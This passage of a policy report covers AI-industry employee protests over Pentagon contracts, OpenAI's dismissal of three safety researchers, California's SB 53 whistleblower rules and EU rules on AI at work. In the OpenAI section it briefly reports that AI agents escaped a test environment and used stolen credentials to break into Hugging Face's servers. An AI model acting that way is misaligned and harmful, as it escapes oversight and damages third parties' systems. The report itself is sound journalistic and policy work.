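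OpenAI signed its own deal at the end of February and said it kept the same limits. Employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Within days the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and reopened it, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. The new terms forbid intentional use for domestic surveillance, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned anyway, citing how the company had handled the deal (Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). The staff helped to change the contract, though their influence can't be separated from that of the customers.

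### Google's classified contract

Turner spent two months trying to stop Google from signing a similar deal. Petitions and mass resignations seemed unlikely to work, because Google had already ignored a large petition on another government contract and could replace most engineers. A few leading researchers were much harder to replace, so Turner focused on one of them, chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal.

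Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief, along with memories of Maven, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google because they feared the company might withdraw again. This is another form of the hold-up problem, because a customer that builds its systems around one supplier suffers if the supplier's staff later force the supplier to pull out.

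Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It included contract language and a review body, appointed by the chief scientist, that could delay a contract by up to ten days. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose any such decisions to all AI staff once a year. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they had not evaluated it when Google signed in late April.

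Nearly 600 employees had just urged Pichai to reject all classified work, arguing that Google could not otherwise be sure of avoiding harmful uses. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that some 20 directors and vice presidents signed the appeal openly. The contract allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety settings if the government asks.

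Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. In October it told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts under its AI principles, lets employees raise concerns safely and forbids retaliation, according to a Chinese-language summary by 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). Hassabis has argued that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

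Turner left, and a Google director resigned in June (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026). In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind. Liguori, who had worked on AI for electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid speaking out would harm their careers.

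DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May, Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. But a British employer legally required to recognise a union has to bargain with it only over pay, hours and holidays, so a union could not make Google discuss which customers it serves.

### When objections worked

The Maven protest suggests three conditions that help objectors. Google was competing for AI specialists, the press covered the protest widely, and little money was at stake. Press reports at the time valued the contract at between $9 million and $15 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. A formal channel, meaning a rule or review that staff can appeal to, may also help, but Google's principles provided one only after the protest. The table applies all four conditions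 to a partial success and a failure.

| Condition | Microsoft, 2025: withdrew some services | Google, 2026: signed the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Little sign of them; Microsoft fired protesters | Present, but no leading researcher publicly threatened to quit |
| Public attention | Intense after The Guardian's report | Weaker, as OpenAI had drawn much of the criticism |
| Little at stake for the company | Yes, one unit's use of some services | No, the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing |
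| Formal channel | Terms of service that already banned mass surveillance | Ethics review, but no rule against the deal |

The Microsoft case shows that objectors can influence their employer without having scarce skills. They had little power as employees, but newspaper evidence that a customer was breaking an existing rule made it awkward for the company to do nothing. Microsoft could also act without losing much, by cutting off some services and keeping the rest of the contract.

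Nobody at Google is known to have used their scarce skills as a threat, so the case does not show that such skills are useless as leverage. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but will not disclose what Dean said in private. Dean left Google that summer, but no public evidence links the departure to the deal.

Engineers' skills may also give them less bargaining power than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs, and companies' hopes of replacing engineers with AI, had weakened the staff's position. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract.

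In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to control swarms of drones by voice, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

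Reviewers can judge a drone contest before the company commits itself because its use is obvious. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, the government decides on the uses later and in secret, so reviewers have almost nothing specific to consider. A formal channel therefore seems to help most when the product or contract has a known purpose. But the contest was also a small piece of business that Google could give up without angering the Pentagon much, which may explain the decision equally well.

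### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some objections concern how a company builds AI rather than who buys it. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had done.

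Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that how the company had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

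The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reason to control what its staff share with outsiders, even outsiders it has invited in. But because OpenAI has not said which information was at issue, other researchers cannot tell what they are allowed to share, and they may tell evaluators less than the rules permit.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, the law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It's unclear whether that means a small safety team or a large part of the staff. The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators.

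The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. A researcher worried about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was on this scale.

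The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally share reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so damages from a private lawsuit are probably the stronger deterrent.

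The three OpenAI researchers may well count as covered employees if California law governs their contracts. But the law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. METR is none of these, so an argument over how Korbak dealt with METR could fall outside this protection. Any employee, whatever their job, can also report to the authorities that a developer has broken SB 53, for instance by publishing misleading statements about its safety measures.

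Engineers who object to military contracts gain much less, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. LawAI points out that even when a report qualifies, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. An engineer could therefore keep their job but still be unable to stop the company from releasing the system.

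## Which lessons carry over to rules for AI at work

California's SB 53 protects some of the people who build AI. Employees whose companies only buy it depend mostly on labour law and agreements with their employers. Governments, unions and employers usually wrote those rules for machines that did one job and stayed the same after purchase. AI often does many jobs and changes after a company starts using it, so some older rights protect workers less than they appear to.

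### What AI has in common with earlier machines

Employers can use AI, like machine tools, in more than one way. A customer-service program can answer customers by itself or suggest replies for an agent to edit. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reported that trade unionists at its January 2026 workshop rejected the idea that AI automatically replaces workers. The Lucas stewards held a similar view of machinery.

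Timing and information matter as much as they did at the Örebro repair shop, where the union made progress only after it had investigated the planning system itself. Software also monitors more workers than before. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' Brussels office, cites a finding that software monitors the performance of 19 per cent of EU workers and allocates tasks to 18 per cent. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) puts both figures at about 27 per cent, although both sources draw on the European Working Conditions Survey.

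The robot studies found no clear sign that works councils reduce robot purchases, but they are less direct evidence about AI because they covered factories. Only 11 per cent of EU manufacturers used AI in 2024, a smaller share than in many other sectors, according to OECD research cited by industriAll Europe.

### Outside suppliers and constant updates

Employers bought technology from outside before AI, as newspapers did with layout programs. But a few companies now supply the models inside thousands of products, so an insurer that rejects one vendor's program may find the same model in the next. This weakens codetermination over the choice of system, because the options have less to do with what the insurer's staff want. It weakens joint design even more, because few employers can get a model retrained for their staff, whereas Kongsberg's machine operators could edit their own programs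 and the graphic workers in UTOPIA had a supplier who listened to them.

Employers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract, which is an argument for giving employees rights at the purchasing stage. American dockworkers already have such a right by contract. Freshfields advises companies to check their duties before they acquire a licence, since some information duties may arise that early. The European Parliament's recommendations would require employers to provide written information about planned systems before making changes that substantially affect working conditions. An employer could meet that deadline even if it had signed with the supplier months earlier.

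Another proposal is to give employees access to what the supplier knows. Norwegian shop stewards won the right to see software documentation in 1975. Aloisi and De Stefano want workers' representatives to know what data and criteria lie behind important decisions, and want vendors to answer for flawed systems while employers remain responsible for using them. But workers may learn less from documents than they did in 1975, because nobody wrote the rules a trained model follows. A council might learn more by running 500 old job applications through a recruiting program twice, changing only the applicants' ages, and comparing the scores.

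Individuals can also use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to request their own data, as Uber drivers have done to defend their rights. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that changes the Commission has proposed would weaken workers' data rights.

A single works council has little influence over an AI supplier because its company is only a small customer, so some proposals would move part of the work to sector-level bodies. The European Parliament encourages guidance on AI for each sector, drawn up with unions and employers. Such guidance is weaker than TCO's label for computer screens, because manufacturers had a commercial reason to obtain the label. The Parliament also wants workplaces to give priority to systems developed and hosted in the EU. That would reduce dependence on foreign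 suppliers, but European suppliers don't have to consult their customers' employees either.

Updates cause a different problem, because a supplier can replace the model behind a program overnight, whereas a lathe works much the same in its tenth year as in its first. Employees who accepted the original version might not accept the new one, so updates weaken every right that employees use only once. The Parliament would make employers consult again when an update directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a set of proposals published at Oxford, recommends yearly impact assessments and stronger consultation rights. According to Freshfields, some French companies have set up AI committees within the works council and agreed how often to consult the council at each stage of a project.

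Holding full talks after every update would not work. If a supplier released a new version every two months and each review took three months, each review would end after the software had already been replaced. The two sides could instead agree on a set of tests, rerun them after each update, and reopen talks only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. Deutsche Telekom's manifesto goes partway toward this by setting fixed rules for checks.

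### One tool for many tasks

The union at Örebro could object to the planning system because everyone knew what it was for. An AI assistant that a company buys for writing letters can also summarise an employee's messages before an appraisal or rank candidates for promotion. Information rights lose much of their value if the employer can truthfully describe a harmless purpose and add others later. Reviewers at Google faced a similar problem with a military contract that allowed any lawful use.

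The remedy is to tie workers' rights to how a tool is used instead of which product it is. The Parliament's test for consultation depends on what a system affects, whatever its name. This matters because, as the resolution notes, employers often get algorithmic management as part of software they already have. The Parliament also wants a health and safety assessment whenever the use of an AI tool changes significantly. Enforcing such rules is harder than checking a purchase, since a manager can put a tool to a new use by typing a question.

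Sometimes staff start using AI without any decision by their employer. They open a chatbot in a web browser and use it for their work, as at the Hamburg company whose works council lost its case over private accounts. Employees then have more individual influence over the technology than the typographers in UTOPIA had over standard newspaper software, but less collective influence, because consultation and codetermination both begin with an employer's plan.

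Suppose ten translators each produce eight pages a day, and three of them quietly start using AI and produce twelve. The average rises to 9.2, and the manager sets a target of ten. The other seven must use AI or miss the target, although the company never decided to introduce it. Aloisi and De Stefano warn that employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes people more efficient, even if staff spend much of their time correcting its mistakes. A general agreement covering all AI used for work, whoever pays for the account, could at least require talks before management raises the target.

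### People who never get the job

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs*, they attributed the gap to people never being hired, not to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. People who are never hired don't elect a works council, attend a union meeting or join a design workshop, so every form of workforce voice is weak here. Stronger rights for existing staff could even make matters worse, since German plants with councils kept more of their workers when they introduced robots but hired fewer new people.

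It is still unclear how much AI has reduced the number of jobs open to newcomers. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) write in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that aggregate data do not yet show immediate displacement. Participants in a Brussels workshop put junior vacancies among the four indicators the EU should watch first. Goodger and Wierzbicka also want AI companies to give researchers access to usage data, which would be more reliable than employers' reports. *The new automation divide*, a study published by the European Economic and Social Committee, found in Eurostat data from 2015 to 2024 a marked decline in routine clerical and administrative jobs, which sped up after generative AI spread in 2022.

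The study concludes that EU policy should explicitly protect entry-level jobs and the chance to learn skills, and explores a tax on AI to discourage firms from replacing too many workers. A tax would reach firms that have no union or works council, but tax officials would have to distinguish replacing workers from assisting them, which is difficult when one program does both. The Parliament is also concerned about entry-level jobs, but mainly asks governments to teach digital skills.

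Unions could bargain for new workers to share in the gains from AI. If a firm that used to take on ten trainees a year planned to take four after introducing AI, an agreement might set the number at seven and pay for the three extra from the savings. Staffing rules like the dockworkers' do something similar. A sector-level union has more reason than a works council to ask for this, since newcomers are its future members, while a council represents people who already have jobs.

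### Rules in force and rules proposed

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. Systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation generally count as high-risk. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the act otherwise requires little of employers except human oversight. The duty to inform workers was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the act that contains Article 26.

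The amendments also mean that AI safety components in machinery, such as a forklift's emergency braking, are no longer directly subject to the act's high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*). The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to a narrower group, people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The EU has about 43 million of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive creates a presumption that they are employees, which a platform can contest. These workers can request human review of significant automated decisions, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated monitoring or decision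 systems or substantially changing their use.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four did so (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by 1 December, and the fourth was apparently Lithuania, judging by a Hungarian report (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Germany missed the deadline, although the Bundesrat, its upper house, had pressed the government for a bill. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026) supports the Bundesrat's idea of making food-delivery platforms employ riders directly. A rider who works for a subcontractor has an employer who does not control the app.

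For everyone else, the Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 to propose rules on algorithmic management, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions. It asked for less than its employment committee had wanted. Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* reports that the centre-right EPP group had the word "legislative" removed. The Commission said in March 2026 that it would respond with a legislative act, and in July it listed AI at work among five areas for its planned Quality Jobs Act. It had not published the act by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers. The law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

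Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell works councils about the rules and parameters behind algorithms that affect working conditions or hiring. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have made employers notify workers before using automated systems for decisions about their jobs. The governor vetoed it, objecting that it covered even harmless tools. In Britain, the TUC published a model bill in 2024 that would make employers consult staff before using AI for high-risk decisions about them.

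| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Right it gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Information |
| Platform Work Directive | Four countries met the 2 December deadline | Consultation, for platform workers only |
| Parliament's recommendations | Not binding | Consultation, aimed at agreement |
| Quality Jobs Act | Not yet published on 1 December | Undecided |
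| Spanish algorithm rule | In force since 2021 | Information |
| California's SB 7 | Vetoed in 2025 | Information |
| British TUC model bill | A union proposal | Consultation |

None of these rules or proposals would let employees block a system until they agreed to it, as German works councils can with software that could monitor staff. The Parliament's recommendations come closest, because they would require employers and employees to seek agreement on new systems and important updates, but the employer could still go ahead if the talks failed.

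### The argument over binding codetermination

Supporters of codetermination over AI can argue that consultation gives an employer little reason to change a plan, because the employer need only hear objections and wait before proceeding. They can add that AI requires repeated decisions about updates and new uses, and an employer who needs consent must seek it each time. Aloisi and De Stefano, who prefer bargaining to consultation, cite the OECD's experiment in three German firms as evidence that involving workers need not reduce productivity.

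Hold-up is less of a worry for AI than for a car press, because companies usually rent AI and risk only what they spend adapting it to their own data. The studies of robots and board seats also give little reason to expect a large fall in investment.

Delay is a more serious objection, since the German procedure can take several months. Suppose an insurer wants to give 400 claims staff an AI assistant that saves each of them an hour a day, worth €30. With 20 working days a month, that comes to €240,000 a month, so a six-month procedure would cost €1.44 million in lost savings. If the agreement led staff to use the assistant better and raised the savings by a tenth, the insurer would need five years to make up the loss, and it would probably have replaced the assistant by then.

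If the agreement also covered later systems, and talks on a similar program took one month instead of six, the insurer would avoid €1.2 million in further delay costs. Codetermination is therefore much cheaper when the first agreement sets general rules, as at Deutsche Telekom and IBM, than when each product needs its own agreement.

Delay can also defeat its purpose, because employees waiting for an approved program may use a private account with no rules at all. Employers' groups also object to the general burden. Pape reports that one of them, BusinessEurope, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. In its position paper *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks the EU to prioritize simpler rules. Small firms have a particularly good argument, since few can spare a lawyer or data specialist for long talks.

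Critics who care about workers object that a stronger right for councils would mostly help people who already have some protection, because most employees in German private firms have no works council. A council might also accept fewer trainees in return for a promise of no dismissals.

Requiring consent from workers only for particular uses of AI, such as monitoring, appraisal and setting targets, would avoid much of the delay while covering the decisions in which workers have most at stake. The rule would need a deadline after which an arbitration body decides, as in the dockworkers' contract. Employers would still be free to replace a department with AI, and that decision needs other measures, such as agreed trainee numbers or compensation that makes firms take displaced workers' losses into account.

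### A study of which AI firms choose

The Oxford Internet Institute's project *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which runs from November 2025 to September 2028, may supply some of the missing evidence. Its researchers are studying German works councils by combining administrative records on firms with new surveys of employers. They want to find out whether firms adopt AI, what kind they adopt and how they use it. Most of the robot studies counted machines, and the Weizenbaum Institute's surveys of AI included only firms with a council.

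If councils influence the choice of system, they should make firms more likely to buy AI that helps staff with their tasks and less likely to buy AI that takes those tasks over. If councils affect only the terms of use, similar firms should buy the same products, but those with councils should offer more training and limit monitoring more strictly. If councils mainly delay adoption, firms with councils should have fewer AI systems or get them later.

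The answers will depend on how the researchers classify AI, because a manager may describe a chatbot as support for staff and still leave posts empty when people resign. Comparing the surveys with employment records could reveal such cases if the records show hires as well as departures. The researchers also face the same selection problem as the robot studies. From December 2027, if the date holds, employers without a council will also have to inform their staff about high-risk systems, which could narrow the difference between employers with and without councils before the project ends.
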